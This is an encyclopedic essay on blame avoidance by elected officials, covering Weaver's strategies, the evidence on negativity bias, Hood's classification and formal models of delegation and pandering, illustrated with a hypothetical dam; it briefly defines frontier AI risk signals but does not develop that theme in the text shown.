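# Blame avoidance by elected officials and its use toward warnings about frontier AI

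## Why officeholders fear blame more than they seek credit

Blame avoidance is what officeholders do to reduce the blame they face or expect. It became a subject of its own in political science in the 1980s, largely through R. Kent Weaver, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, and that this preference changes which policies governments adopt.

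Suppose engineers report to a regional governor that an old dam has a one in fifty chance of failing in a severe flood over the next ten years. Lowering the reservoir would make the dam safe, but several hundred farms would lose their irrigation water and a lakeside resort would close. The farmers would know within weeks what they had lost and who was responsible. The people in the valley below would gain protection from a flood that will probably never come. If the governor waits, most likely nothing will happen before the next election. If the dam breaks, people will die, and reporters will find the engineers' report within a day.

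A governor acting only in the public interest would weigh the chance of a flood and the damage it would do against the farmers' losses, but one who worries about blame also has to consider who will be angry, how soon, and at whom. That often favours waiting, but a written warning on file is a reason to act, because ignoring it would look terrible afterwards.

Governments that hear warnings about artificial intelligence face much the same choice. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk signal is a public warning, test result or incident suggesting that frontier AI could cause serious harm, without proving that it will.

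### Three motives

Before Weaver, the standard picture of an elected politician came from David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Mayhew treated members of Congress as people who want re-election above all and pursue it partly by credit claiming, which means seeking recognition from voters for benefits they have delivered or say they have delivered. Weaver agreed that politicians claim credit and that many also want good policy for its own sake. But he argued that most officeholders minimise blame and only satisfice on credit and good policy, meaning that they settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one. Such a legislator takes credit when it is easy to get and backs sound policy when that is safe, but will give up a good deal of both to avoid blame.

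The motives lead to different conduct, and Weaver compared how each leads an officeholder to treat costs, discretion (the power to decide a matter oneself) and leadership.

| Motive | Costs and benefits | Discretion | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | Weighs total benefits against total costs, whoever bears them | Wants as much as the policy needs | Leads where he or she thinks the policy right |
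| Credit claiming | Wants visible benefits for constituents, traceable to his or her own work | Keeps it, because an automatic benefit earns no thanks | Leads on popular causes |
| Blame avoidance | Keeps losses to constituents small, even if larger gains go with them | Gives it up where any choice will make enemies | Hangs back and lets others go first |

Weaver's most surprising prediction, in the column on discretion, is that politicians sometimes give up power even when keeping it would let them claim credit. Until 1972, for example, Congress passed a law each time it raised Social Security benefits, and members could tell pensioners that they had voted for the increase. That year Congress tied future increases to consumer prices. A politician who wanted only credit would never have agreed. One who was tired of defending each vote on the size of the increase might well have, and so might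 one who simply thought that pensions should keep up with inflation. The act alone doesn't show which motive was at work.

### Negativity bias and the evidence for it

Weaver attributes the ranking to negativity bias, voters' tendency to notice and punish losses more than they notice and reward equal gains. Suppose a measure takes $100 from each of a thousand constituents and gives $100 to each of another thousand. If the gain wins over ten voters and the loss drives away thirty, the politician loses twenty votes overall, and the gains would have to be about three times as large to offset the losses.

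Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, later distinguished two tendencies that can produce that result. One is loss aversion, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described as people being more sensitive to a loss than to an equivalent gain. The other is a bias in attention that leads people to take in more negative than positive information. Weaver used the name negativity bias only for the second tendency, but the wider sense given above covers both. Because of the attention bias, a voter who disliked losing $100 only as much as she enjoyed gaining it might still hear far more about the losses.

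In 1986 Weaver pointed to three studies of American elections. One, by Howard Bloom and Douglas Price (1975), compared votes for Congress with short-run changes in the economy and found that voters punished parties for downturns but did not reward them to the same degree for prosperity. Another, by Gerald Wright (1977), examined the House Judiciary Committee's July 1974 vote on impeaching President Nixon. Republicans who stood by Nixon lost votes that November, while members who voted to impeach made no comparable gain. Only seventeen Republicans sat on the committee, so that comparison is weak evidence on its own.

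The third study, Kernell's *Presidential Popularity and Negative Voting* (1977), examined midterm elections, in which the president's party usually does badly. Kernell noticed that even very popular presidents barely escaped this pattern. In 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, 74 percent of Americans approved of President Kennedy, yet the Democrats won little more than 52 percent of the congressional vote, no better than their weakest midterm result under a Republican president. Using surveys from the midterms of 1946 to 1966, and allowing for party loyalty, Kernell found that people who disapproved of the president were generally more likely to turn out and vote against his party than those who approved were to turn out and vote for it.

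Calvert and Isaac (1978) challenged Kernell's argument early on in *The Inherent Disadvantage of the Presidential Party in Midterm Congressional Elections*. They accepted that disapproving voters were overrepresented at midterms but complained that nobody had explained why. They offered another reason for the president's party to lose seats. Voters know little about the party's local candidate, so they guess the candidate's views from the president's. The president has one set of positions for all 435 districts, and it doesn't suit many of them. Candidates of the other party aren't tied to a president and can fit their message to the district. This account doesn't depend on negativity bias, and it also explains 1934, when the president's party gained seats. It weakens the inference from midterm losses to biased voters but does not contradict Kernell's survey finding.

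Later work has only partly upheld negativity bias. Most of it concerns the economy, where scholars use the term "grievance asymmetry" for the pattern Bloom and Price found. Nannestad and Paldam, in *The Grievance Asymmetry Revisited*, examined the economic voting of 17,100 Danes between 1986 and 1992 and found a reaction about three times larger to a worsening economy than to an improving one. Maloney and Pickering, in *Voting and the economic cycle*, used results from over 400 general elections and found that incumbents lost votes in downswings but made no significant gains in upswings. Their explanation, however, relies on differences among voters and has little to do with the psychology of loss. Some voters reward any growth, while others dislike booms and slumps alike and care about the long-run trend. The two groups cancel out in an upswing, but both turn on the government in a downswing.

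The broadest survey evidence gives little support to the idea that voters punish a bad economy more than they reward a good one. Park (2019), in *Punishing without rewards?*, combined surveys from 122 elections in 42 democracies with economic statistics and found this asymmetry only in some groups of voters, and only with some economic measures.

Economic growth is a poor stand-in for a politician's decisions. Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2017) came closer to Weaver's subject in *Risky business?*. They recorded each change to pension and unemployment protection law, in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014, as a cutback or an expansion. They then compared the counts with the government's standing in the polls a year later, allowing for the economy and the government's time in office. The figures below are percentage points of support per change in the law.

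| Programme | Effect of a cutback | Effect of an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| British unemployment protection | −0.6 | +2.3 |
| Danish pensions | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Danish unemployment protection | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Only the result for British pensions is in the direction Weaver would expect, and the gap between punishment and reward there is too small to distinguish from chance. In British unemployment protection the reward was significantly larger than the punishment, though Britain had few such expansions to measure. Oddly, Danish governments lost support when they made unemployment benefits more generous, so the last row is no evidence about rewards in either direction.

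Psychologists have documented the bias well, and Lee and colleagues did not conclude that voters lack it. They suspected that governments write cutbacks into technical rules that few people follow and publicize expansions widely. If so, equal reactions to a quiet cut and a publicized expansion would mean that voters react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain when they notice both. The idea is plausible but makes Weaver's premise hard to test, because successful blame avoidance would keep the bias from showing up in polling data. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls what people see. Owen (2008), in *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change*, gave participants information about an incumbent's record and found clear evidence that they responded asymmetrically to policy actions.

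So there is strong evidence that the bias affects how people judge, but much weaker evidence that it generally affects how they vote. This is only a limited problem for Weaver's account of politicians, because politicians act on what they expect voters to do. In the 1946 campaign, President Truman's approval had fallen to 32 percent, and Democratic leaders asked him not to campaign for them. Kernell recounts that many Democratic candidates played recordings of the late President Roosevelt instead. They acted out of fear, without statistical evidence of how voters would respond.

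Opponents also affect how much blame politicians face. By 2013 Weaver was describing blame as something American parties manufacture, in policymaking as well as in campaigns. Tight budgets had left fewer new benefits to take credit for. Polarised parties had fewer potential partners on the other side to offend, and close national contests tempted them to attack now and bargain after the next election. Politicians in that setting have reason to fear blame even if voters weigh gains and losses equally, because opponents will spend money publicising the losses.

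### Which choices generate blame

Fear of blame dominates only some decisions. Weaver sorted decisions into a four-cell table by the costs and benefits that an officeholder's constituents perceive.

| | Low costs to constituents | High costs to constituents |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefits to constituents** | Credit claiming | Blame avoidance |
| **Low benefits to constituents** | Good policy | Blame avoidance |

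A new bridge paid for by the national treasury brings constituents high benefits at low cost, so every local politician will want credit for it. When constituents neither gain nor lose much, as with a technical reform of patent procedure, the officeholder is free to do what seems right. High costs with low benefits invite blame. The disputed case is when costs and benefits are both high. If voters weighed the two equally, an officeholder could hope to gain at least as much credit as blame. Weaver expects officeholders to avoid blame in this case because of negativity bias, so his prediction is only as secure as the evidence for that bias.

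Lee and colleagues estimated that when a British government made one cutback and one expansion in pensions in the same year, its support stayed roughly the same, and that the same combination in unemployment protection raised its support by 1.7 points. Governments could offset the blame for cutbacks by expanding benefits, at least when they made the cutbacks and expansions in separate changes to the law.

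The table places a choice by its perceived effects, which can differ from its actual ones. Any engineer would say the dam has large benefits, but the people in the valley do not feel them, so for the governor the choice belongs at the bottom right.

Weaver also described four situations that generate blame.

- **Constituents' interests conflict, and one group's gain is another's loss.** A tariff on imported steel helps a state's steelworkers and hurts its machine makers, who buy steel. With negativity bias, the machine makers' anger outweighs the steelworkers' gratitude.
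- **Every available option hurts some constituents.** In the early 1980s Social Security was within months of being unable to pay full benefits. Congress could raise taxes, trim benefits or let the payments fall short, and none of these would please anyone.
- **Constituents are overwhelmingly on one side.** In September 1986, two months before the midterm elections, the House of Representatives passed a $6 billion anti-drug package and backed the use of the military against drugs. A member who doubted that soldiers would help had every reason to keep quiet and vote yes.
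- **The officeholder's own interests run against the constituents'.** Members of Congress who vote themselves a pay rise are the plainest case.

The drug bill shows that fear of blame can also produce a great deal of action. Weaver called this response "jumping on the bandwagon". The same issue can also pass from one situation to another while the underlying danger stays the same. As long as the engineers' letter sits in a file, the governor has to weigh the farmers' opposition against an improbable flood. If a similar dam bursts two valleys away, the chance that this one will fail does not change, but nearly everyone now wants the reservoir lowered. The governor, who had been waiting for further studies, orders it lowered within days.

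## The strategies and when each is expected

The governor avoided blame twice, first by waiting for further studies and then by lowering the reservoir as soon as nearly everyone wanted it lowered. Weaver's 1986 article listed eight ways of avoiding blame, and the governor could use any of them at the dam.

| Strategy | How it works | What the governor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda limitation | Keeps a choice that could bring blame off the formal agenda | Never let the cabinet discuss the engineers' report |
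| Redefine the issue | Finds a new option that hides or spreads the losses | Lower the water a little each year and describe it as maintenance |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends money so that a group does not suffer its loss, or not yet | Pay for patching the dam every spring so that the farms keep their water |
| Pass the buck | Makes someone else take the decision | Ask the national dam safety agency to rule on the water level |
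| Find a scapegoat | Blames someone else | Say that the last governor let the dam decay |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Switches to the popular side | Order the reservoir lowered once another dam has burst |
| Circle the wagons | Spreads blame among as many policymakers as possible | Get the leaders of every party to announce the decision together |
| Stop me before I kill again | Keeps popular measures that the officeholder thinks unwise from coming up | Back a law fixing a maximum water level, so that farmers cannot ask for more each dry summer |

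Circling the wagons helped Congress rescue Social Security in 1983. President Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, both endorsed a package of tax rises and benefit cuts, so neither party could easily campaign against the other over it.

In the last strategy, officeholders who dislike a popular policy but would be blamed for opposing it support a rule that keeps the question from coming up. Some fiscal conservatives did this when they backed the 1972 law tying Social Security benefits to prices. They thought Congress was raising benefits too fast, but they could not safely vote against an increase in an election year.

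Agenda limitation, buck-passing and scapegoating need a closer look, because they are the easiest to confuse with ordinary government.

### Agenda limitation

Agenda limitation works because voters find it easier to blame someone for a decision, or for a public refusal to decide, than for a discussion that never took place.

Officeholders sometimes keep a whole subject out of public view. Economic integration with the European Union is a sensitive issue in Swiss politics, and Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, cite research finding that the Swiss increasingly reach international agreements in private and adapt national law only indirectly.

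In other cases everyone knows about the subject, and officeholders keep only the painful options from coming to a vote. Weaver's example is the federal budget of 1981. President Reagan wanted Congress to cut spending on many programmes. Democratic leaders in the House of Representatives tried to split the package into several votes, which would have put the president's supporters on record against particular programmes their constituents liked. The House narrowly rejected that plan and voted on the package as a whole. Members who voted yes could tell constituents they had supported the president's economic programme, and they never had to vote separately against any one benefit.

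The cuts went through, so in this case agenda limitation helped a government act. A researcher who looks for the strategy only where governments do nothing will miss such cases.

To limit the agenda, an officeholder needs some control over what comes up, as committee chairs and cabinets have. It also helps if few outsiders care. Hinterleitner and Sager doubt that careful design can do much to hide a cut that already has the public's attention. Opponents have good reason to force a vote, as the House Democrats tried to do in 1981. Some choices also have deadlines. Social Security was going to run short of money in 1983 whether or not Congress wanted to discuss it.

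Agenda limitation can also make the eventual blame worse. If reporters find out that the governor kept the engineers' report from the cabinet, they can write about the concealment as well as the dam.

### Buck-passing

Buck-passing means making someone else take a decision that could bring blame. The officeholder may not object to the decision itself.

Weaver saw Congress do this with trade. Members can vote for a steel tariff expecting the president to veto it. The steelworkers see that their representative tried to help and direct their anger at the president, and the tariff never raises steel prices. This works only if the president vetoes the bill, because otherwise Congress would share the blame for higher prices.

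Another of Weaver's examples is the automatic budget cut. In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set steadily falling limits on the federal deficit and ordered cuts across many programmes whenever the deficit was going to exceed them. Members could promise to balance the budget without voting for any particular cut. The law gave the job of setting the size of the cuts to the comptroller general, who heads the auditing office of Congress. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress could remove could not hold that power. Under the law's fallback procedure, Congress then had to vote on the cuts itself. The following year Congress gave the job to the president's budget office.

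Buck-passing needs a recipient who has the authority to decide and cannot hand the decision back. The officeholder also needs the formal power to delegate the decision, and Hinterleitner and Sager point out that subordinates and neighbouring departments may resist taking it. Even then, voters may still hold the officeholder responsible. For example, politicians who must approve early parole for potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions. Their advice gives some cover, but the politicians still bear political responsibility for the release.

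Politicians who pass the buck also give up the credit if things go well. If the national agency keeps the reservoir full and the dam holds, the farmers will thank the agency. A governor who is fairly sure that a decision will turn out well should want to keep it.

Delegation means formally handing a task or power to another body, and it is buck-passing only when the motive is to escape blame. A legislature may let a central bank set interest rates because bankers know more about inflation, or because politicians would be tempted to cut rates before every election. It may also want to escape blame for expensive mortgages, and the law creating the bank will look the same whichever reason mattered most.

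### Scapegoating

Scapegoating means blaming someone else for a decision or outcome one had a part in. A governor who passes the buck has someone else decide about the dam, while a governor who scapegoats may have made the decision personally and tries to get people to blame someone else for it.

Weaver noted that politicians often blame their predecessors. A new government that cuts spending, for example, can say that the last one left it no choice. The excuse works because it is often partly true, but it becomes harder to believe with each year in office. After two terms, a governor who blames the previous governor for poor maintenance of a dam also has to explain why he didn't repair it in eight years.

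Officeholders also commonly blame subordinates, and can demote one to quieten critics. Ministers can become scapegoats too. Hinterleitner and Sager note that a minister under attack depends heavily on the head of government, who may decide that sacrificing the minister will make the government more popular.

Blaming someone else works only if the accusation is plausible. It is more likely to fail when the officeholder was closely involved in the decision, or when the accused can produce documents and find a newspaper willing to print them. It is more likely to work for a popular officeholder, because voters are more willing to accept an excuse from someone they trust.

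Earlier buck-passing also helps. If the national agency set the water level and the dam breaks, the governor can blame the agency. This is why the two strategies often occur together.

### Where delay belongs

Delaying a decision can be part of at least three of Weaver's eight strategies, but it is not itself one of them.

Under agenda limitation, an officeholder can set up a study commission and tell it to report after the election. In December 1981 President Reagan created a commission on Social Security with a deadline at the end of 1982, after the midterm elections. Candidates asked about benefits that autumn could reply that the commission was still working.

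Governments also delay when they throw good money after bad. A government that keeps lending to a failing shipyard postpones the closure and the workers' anger. It has made at least one decision, and has paid to delay the loss.

Legislators can also vote for losses that start much later. The 1983 Social Security law raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, starting with people who turned 62 in 2000. This fits best under redefining the issue in Weaver's list, since the design made the loss harder to notice.

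These differences matter when classifying a real decision. Suppose the governor announces an eighteen-month study of the dam. If its purpose is to keep the question away from voters until after the election, it is agenda limitation. If the governor has promised to do whatever the study panel recommends, the panel is making the decision, and the governor may be passing the buck. If the state spends money on temporary repairs in the meantime, some of the delay comes from throwing good money after bad. The engineers may also need eighteen months to drill into the dam and test the samples, in which case the study is not evidence of blame avoidance.

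A record that the government delayed is incomplete without the method, because the method affects what to expect next. A governor who is limiting the agenda will try to stop legislators from raising the subject before the study is finished. One who is passing the buck has no reason to silence them and will keep reminding everyone that the panel is in charge. If the governor is paying for temporary repairs, they will appear in the budget and probably cost more each year.

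### Hood's three groups

Weaver's list is easy to use but has no organising principle. The British political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), sorted blame avoidance by what the officeholder tries to shape: public impressions, the organisation of government, or its policies and routines. Hinterleitner's *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* (2020) describes this as the most widely used scheme.

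An earlier paper, by Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, defined the groups as follows.

- Presentational strategies try to change what people think, through spin, excuses or arguments that the action was justified.
- Agency strategies limit an officeholder's formal responsibility, usually by delegation.
- Policy strategies shape policies or procedures so that they attract less criticism, often by leaving officials with no discretion.

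"Agency" here refers to who acts, and an agency strategy need not involve a government agency.

In Hood's account, people blame someone when they perceive a harm and hold that person responsible for it. Agency strategies work on responsibility. If the national agency sets the water level, the governor may escape blame even if the valley floods. Presentational strategies can work on either part, since the governor can deny that the dam is dangerous or deny having been told. Policy strategies can reduce the harm that people notice or tie officials to a rule so that nobody appears to have chosen the harm.

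The groups also differ in timing. Hood and colleagues argue that agency and policy strategies deflect blame only if they are in place before trouble starts, whereas officeholders can use presentational strategies before or after. For example, a governor who transfers a dam to a national agency after it bursts is unlikely to escape blame.

### Before and after the blame

Hinterleitner and Sager base their account on the difference between anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before any blame has arisen, and reactive blame avoidance, which happens afterward. They treat the two as successive games and use a simple probability tree to show how they connect.

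Let p be the probability that an event in an officeholder's area becomes a public controversy. If it does, let q be the probability that the controversy harms the officeholder, through a lost election or a forced resignation. The overall chance of harm is p × q.

Suppose p is 0.4 and q is 0.5 for the governor, so the overall chance is 0.2. Keeping the engineers' report off the agenda might halve p, reducing the overall chance to 0.1. Giving the decision to the national agency would leave p unchanged but might halve q, with the same result. Concealing the report, however, could also make any controversy much more damaging. If concealment halved p but raised q to 0.9, the overall chance would be 0.18, only slightly below the original 0.2.

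Anticipatory blame avoidance can therefore work on both probabilities. Reactive blame avoidance can reduce only q, because the controversy has already begun.

The two also draw on different resources. In the anticipatory game, an officeholder needs enough information to see trouble coming and enough formal power to rearrange responsibilities. These resources are limited, since nobody can delegate everything, so the officeholder has to choose which risks to prepare for. Once a serious controversy breaks out, Hinterleitner and Sager expect the officeholder to use every available resource to survive it. Skill in argument, popularity and party support then matter a great deal, as do any earlier arrangements for sharing responsibility.

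### How the schemes fit together

Hinterleitner and Sager class passing the buck and circling the wagons as agency strategies. The other placements here follow from the definitions.

| Weaver's strategy | Hood's group | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda limitation | Policy, or agency if a commission takes over the question | Anticipatory |
| Redefine the issue | Policy if the losses change, presentational if only the description does | Mostly anticipatory |
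| Throw good money after bad | Policy | Mostly anticipatory |
| Pass the buck | Agency | Anticipatory |
| Find a scapegoat | Presentational | Mostly reactive |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Policy | Either |
| Circle the wagons | Agency | Anticipatory |
| Stop me before I kill again | Policy | Anticipatory |

Weaver's eight strategies cover little of what officeholders do once they are in trouble. Scapegoating is the only one used mainly at that stage, and the list does not separately include denying that anything went wrong, offering an excuse or apologising.

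Researchers classify automatic rules differently. Weaver treated automatic budget cuts as buck-passing because they spare legislators a painful choice. Under Hood's definition, a rule that removes discretion is a policy strategy, and Hinterleitner and Sager classify automatic inflation adjustments to benefits that way. The 1985 deficit law fits both categories because it contained a formula and named an official to apply it.

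Scholars also disagree about how to classify spreading blame. Hinterleitner and Sager count it as an agency strategy because it changes who is responsible. Hood counts a similar strategy, herding, as a policy strategy. In herding, officials all do the same thing so that nobody stands out.

The newer schemes also put delay in more than one category. Hinterleitner and Sager list postponement, along with delegation, as an agency strategy, but they class adopting a policy whose losses arrive late as a policy strategy. This is close to the difference between the Social Security commission, which postponed a decision, and the higher pension age, which postponed a loss.

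Commissions are the hardest to classify, because the strategy depends on when the government appointed the commission and what powers it had. A commission that studies the dam before a flood and reports after the election limits the agenda. If it has the power to set the water level, the governor has passed the buck. An inquiry appointed after the dam has burst is reactive. Hinterleitner treats it as a presentational strategy, since launching one shows that the government is doing something. Hood and colleagues class it as a way of admitting a problem while leaving open who was responsible.

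An inquiry after one disaster may also prepare the government for the next. Hood and colleagues note that officeholders in a scandal may revise their agency and policy strategies for the future. A safety board created after a dam fails will do little for the current governor but may protect the next one from blame, so the reform is partly reactive and partly anticipatory.

### Which strategy should appear where

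The four situations that generate blame should favour different strategies.

| Situation | Strategies to expect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One group's gain is another's loss | Agenda limitation, or spending to protect the losers | Any choice makes an enemy, and negativity bias makes the losers count for more |
| Every option hurts some constituents | Buck-passing, circling the wagons and scapegoating | Someone has to act, so officeholders try to shift or share the blame |
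| Constituents are overwhelmingly on one side | Jumping on the bandwagon | Agreeing with them is cheap and resisting is dangerous |
| The officeholder's interests run against the constituents' | Agenda limitation or buck-passing | An open vote would show the conflict plainly |

Disputes over where to bury nuclear waste often belong in the first row. The last row includes pay rises for members of Congress. Under a 1967 law, a commission and the president proposed these rises, which took effect unless Congress objected.

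Officeholders should also do more to avoid blame when they feel less secure. Hinterleitner and Sager stress that the perceived threat matters more than the actual one. A government with a large lead in the polls may push through an unpopular policy without hiding it. In policy areas prone to crises, Hinterleitner and Sager expect officeholders to care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, and so to set up more arm's-length regulators, automatic rules and complicated partnerships than in quieter areas.

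Hood and colleagues expected officeholders to retreat in stages after a public failure. They would first deny that there was a problem. If that became untenable, they would admit the problem but deny responsibility, perhaps by blaming someone else or waiting for an inquiry. They would accept responsibility only under continued pressure. Some failures are too obvious to deny, so an officeholder might reasonably start at the second stage. But if officeholders generally accepted responsibility immediately, blame avoidance would be a poor explanation of their conduct.

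Hinterleitner and Sager expect an officeholder to suffer regardless of tactics when the loss is large and everyone can see who was responsible. Skill at avoiding blame should matter more when fewer people care about the issue or when many organisations were involved, as with a late and expensive public project. An approaching election makes matters worse for the accused, because opponents save their best accusations for the weeks before a vote.

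### Presidents, parliaments and autocrats

Weaver also expected the choice of strategy to differ between systems of government. The table below extends his argument to agenda limitation, where the same reasoning applies.

| System | Buck-passing | Scapegoating | Agenda limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential, with separated powers | Easy, because president and legislature can each leave decisions to the other | Common, but the accused can answer back | Valuable to individual legislators, whose votes are on record |
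| Parliamentary, with one party in control | Hard, because voters know who governs | More attractive, with predecessors as an obvious target | Easier for the cabinet, which largely controls the timetable |
| Authoritarian | Hard for the leader, who holds the final say | Common, because subordinates cannot safely reply | Easy, unless a crisis forces the issue |

Avoiding blame should be harder in a parliamentary system, where power is more concentrated. In the United States, a legislator can vote for a tariff and rely on the president to stop it. A British prime minister with a majority has no one to rely on in this way. The cabinet proposes the law and its own party passes it, so people hurt by the law know whom to blame. The government can set up an independent regulator, but it can usually change the regulator's powers with another law, and the opposition will point this out.

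Individual members of parliament are better protected from blame than members of Congress because they normally vote with their party, and voters judge the party more than the member. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect parties and whole governments to do more of the blame avoidance in countries with strong party discipline. The difficulty in passing the buck that Weaver predicts applies to the government, and it should be greatest where one party governs alone in a centralised state. Germany also has a parliamentary system, but its federal government can leave decisions to the states or blame them for the results.

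Weaver expected scapegoating to be common where power is concentrated. Leaders who control everything cannot easily claim that someone else made a decision, but they can say that others carried it out badly. In March 1930, after the forced creation of collective farms had caused unrest across the Soviet countryside, Stalin published an article in *Pravda* blaming local officials who had become "dizzy with success". The officials had been following the leadership's policy but could hardly say so in *Pravda* themselves.

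Hinterleitner later argues that complex institutions offer a minister many possible scapegoats, because outsiders struggle to see who was responsible. That suggests more scapegoating where power is dispersed, the reverse of what Weaver expected. Both could be right if leaders with concentrated power need scapegoats more, because they have few other ways to avoid blame, while politicians in fragmented systems find them more easily. Counting accusations would then be a poor test by itself, and a study would also have to record whether the officeholder could have passed the buck beforehand and whether the public believed the accusation.

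### Can the categories explain anything?

The categories overlap, and together they seem to cover anything an officeholder might do. If the governor ignores the dam, that counts as agenda limitation. Ordering a study counts as delay, asking the national agency as buck-passing, and lowering the reservoir after a disaster elsewhere as jumping on the bandwagon. A theory with a name for every possible action could never be wrong, and it would do little to explain why this governor waited.

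Hinterleitner and Sager concede part of this, complaining that the term "blame avoidance" has become fuzzy because different groups of scholars use it for different things. As a remedy, they distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. The distinction makes some cases clearer, but a commission appointed after one flood and before the next is still both reactive and anticipatory.

Overlap alone is not a serious fault, because the categories describe methods and a politician can use several in one decision. The governor would do this by asking the national agency to rule on the dam and telling it to report after the election. The second part of the objection is more serious, because a label such as agenda limitation implies a motive. Once someone has applied it to a year when the governor was quiet about the dam, it is easy to forget that nobody has shown why.

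One reply in the literature is to make predictions that could fail. The staged retreat is an example, since ministers who accepted responsibility at the start would count against it. This works fairly well for reactive blame avoidance, which happens in public, because newspapers record what ministers said and in what order.

Anticipatory blame avoidance is much harder to test. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that when it works very well, the controversy never happens and there is little to study. Showing that an arrangement deflects blame also doesn't prove that it was created for that purpose. A dam safety agency may protect the governor even if an earlier legislature created it purely to make dams safer. And because the theory emphasizes perceived threats, a defender can always say that an apparently secure governor felt insecure.

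They suggest two ways around this. One is to compare policy areas. If officeholders build such arrangements to escape blame, they should be more common where the risk of blame is high. But those areas are often also technically difficult or dangerous, and a government might want independent experts there for that reason alone. A fair comparison would need areas that were equally difficult but attracted different amounts of blame.

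The other way is to start from an existing institution and trace the decisions that produced it, looking for evidence of what its creators wanted. This is slower, but it can be applied to a single case. A strong pattern across many policy areas would not show why one governor ordered one study. For that, a researcher needs evidence of motive, such as the minutes of the meeting that set the deadline.

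## Models of acting, delegating and waiting

Researchers use formal models to work out what an officeholder with given motives would do when voters have incomplete information. In several of these models, politicians behave much as Weaver described even though the voters have no negativity bias. This matters because the evidence that the bias affects elections is weak.

### Why legislators delegate

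In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, the American political scientist Morris Fiorina (1982) asked why Congress so often sets up a regulatory agency instead of writing a specific law for the courts to enforce. He listed several possible reasons, including a belief that agencies work better, but drew no firm conclusion. Another was that legislators want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly. Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982) describe the model he built on that reason in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*.

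The legislator in the model knows who will gain and who will lose from a regulation. Under a specific law, the legislator gets all the credit from the winners and all the blame from the losers. If an agency enforces the regulation, it gets some of the credit and some of the blame.

Suppose a regulation would bring a legislator 10 units of credit and 14 of blame. Writing a specific law would leave the legislator 4 units worse off. Delegating to an agency that absorbs half the credit and half the blame would reduce the loss to 2, so the legislator delegates. If the regulation instead brought 14 units of credit and 10 of blame, the legislator would gain 4 from a specific law and only 2 from delegating, so the legislator would write the law. Fiorina concluded that wide support in Congress for a regulatory agency should make people suspicious about how much good the regulation will do.

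The agency may absorb a larger share of the blame than of the credit. A trade association follows Congress closely and knows which legislators to thank, while scattered consumers may see only the agency's name on the rule. If the legislator keeps 90 percent of the 14 units of credit but only half of the 10 units of blame, delegating brings a gain of 7.6 units, almost twice the gain from a specific law. Legislators can then earn more credit by helping constituents who complain about the agency.

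All this depends on voters giving the agency part of the blame. A challenger could remind voters who created the agency, but Aranson and colleagues thought this would seldom work, because few voters notice the losses. They were more troubled by the assumption that legislators know who will win and lose. Most agencies arise from conflicts between several groups, and often nobody can predict which one the agency will favour.

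For such cases, Aranson and colleagues developed another of Fiorina's ideas, which they called a regulatory lottery. Suppose a rule could be strict, moderate or lax. One legislator values these outcomes at 10, 2 and 0, and an opponent values them at 0, 2 and 10. An even chance of a strict or a lax rule is worth 5 to each, while a guaranteed moderate rule is worth only 2. Both therefore vote for a vague law that leaves the choice to an agency. Aranson and colleagues thought Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, in this way. The explanation works only for legislators who prefer a gamble to its average value, which economists do not usually assume. In this model, each side delegates because it hopes to win, not to shift blame.

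### What voters infer from a choice

Voters can also learn what a politician wants from the decisions he or she makes. Fox and Jordan (2011), in *Delegation and accountability*, modelled legislators who can set policy themselves or leave it to an expert bureaucrat, and who consider how each choice will look at the next election. They found conditions under which delegation gives a politician "plausible deniability". Suppose the people below the dam want a low reservoir and the governor secretly sides with the farmers. If the governor decides to keep the reservoir full, voters can see whose side the governor is on. If the governor lets an engineer decide and the engineer keeps it full, voters cannot tell whether the governor wanted this outcome or just trusted the engineer.

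The engineer's expertise is essential because it gives the governor an innocent reason to delegate. Fox and Jordan concluded that voters are sometimes better off when legislators have less freedom to delegate. Aranson and colleagues went further and wanted the courts to revive constitutional limits on delegation generally, but this would also prevent experts from making some decisions that they would make better than legislators.

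Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled a form of jumping on the bandwagon in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). An executive has information about which policy is better, while voters start with their own opinion and may learn the truth before the election. The executive panders by choosing the policy voters favour despite knowing that another would serve them better. Whether the executive gains by pandering depends on how competent the executive is, how good the challenger looks and how likely voters are to learn the results in time. In some conditions the executive does best by taking an unpopular decision that is in the public interest.

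In an account of this research, Snyder (2011) explains the incentive with a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth. In the model, voters re-elect an incumbent who chose the popular policy unless events prove it wrong, but re-elect one who chose the unpopular policy only if events prove it right. If voters have a 60 percent chance of learning the truth, an incumbent would need to be more than 83 percent sure that the unpopular policy is right before choosing it, because only then does the chance of being proved right exceed one half. If voters have less than an even chance of learning the truth, the popular policy is always safer.

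This means that an official who receives a warning is politically safer waiting if most voters think it exaggerated and acting if they are frightened, even if the action is useless. Snyder's example is Earl Warren, the governor of California, who denounced loyalty oaths for university staff and seven months later, facing re-election in 1950, proposed one for all state employees. Warren later wrote that the oath went against the spirit of the First Amendment and was unlikely to work.

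Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*, they found that presidents with approval well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. This complicates the expectation that insecure officeholders avoid blame most, since avoiding blame does little to help a president who is very likely to lose anyway.

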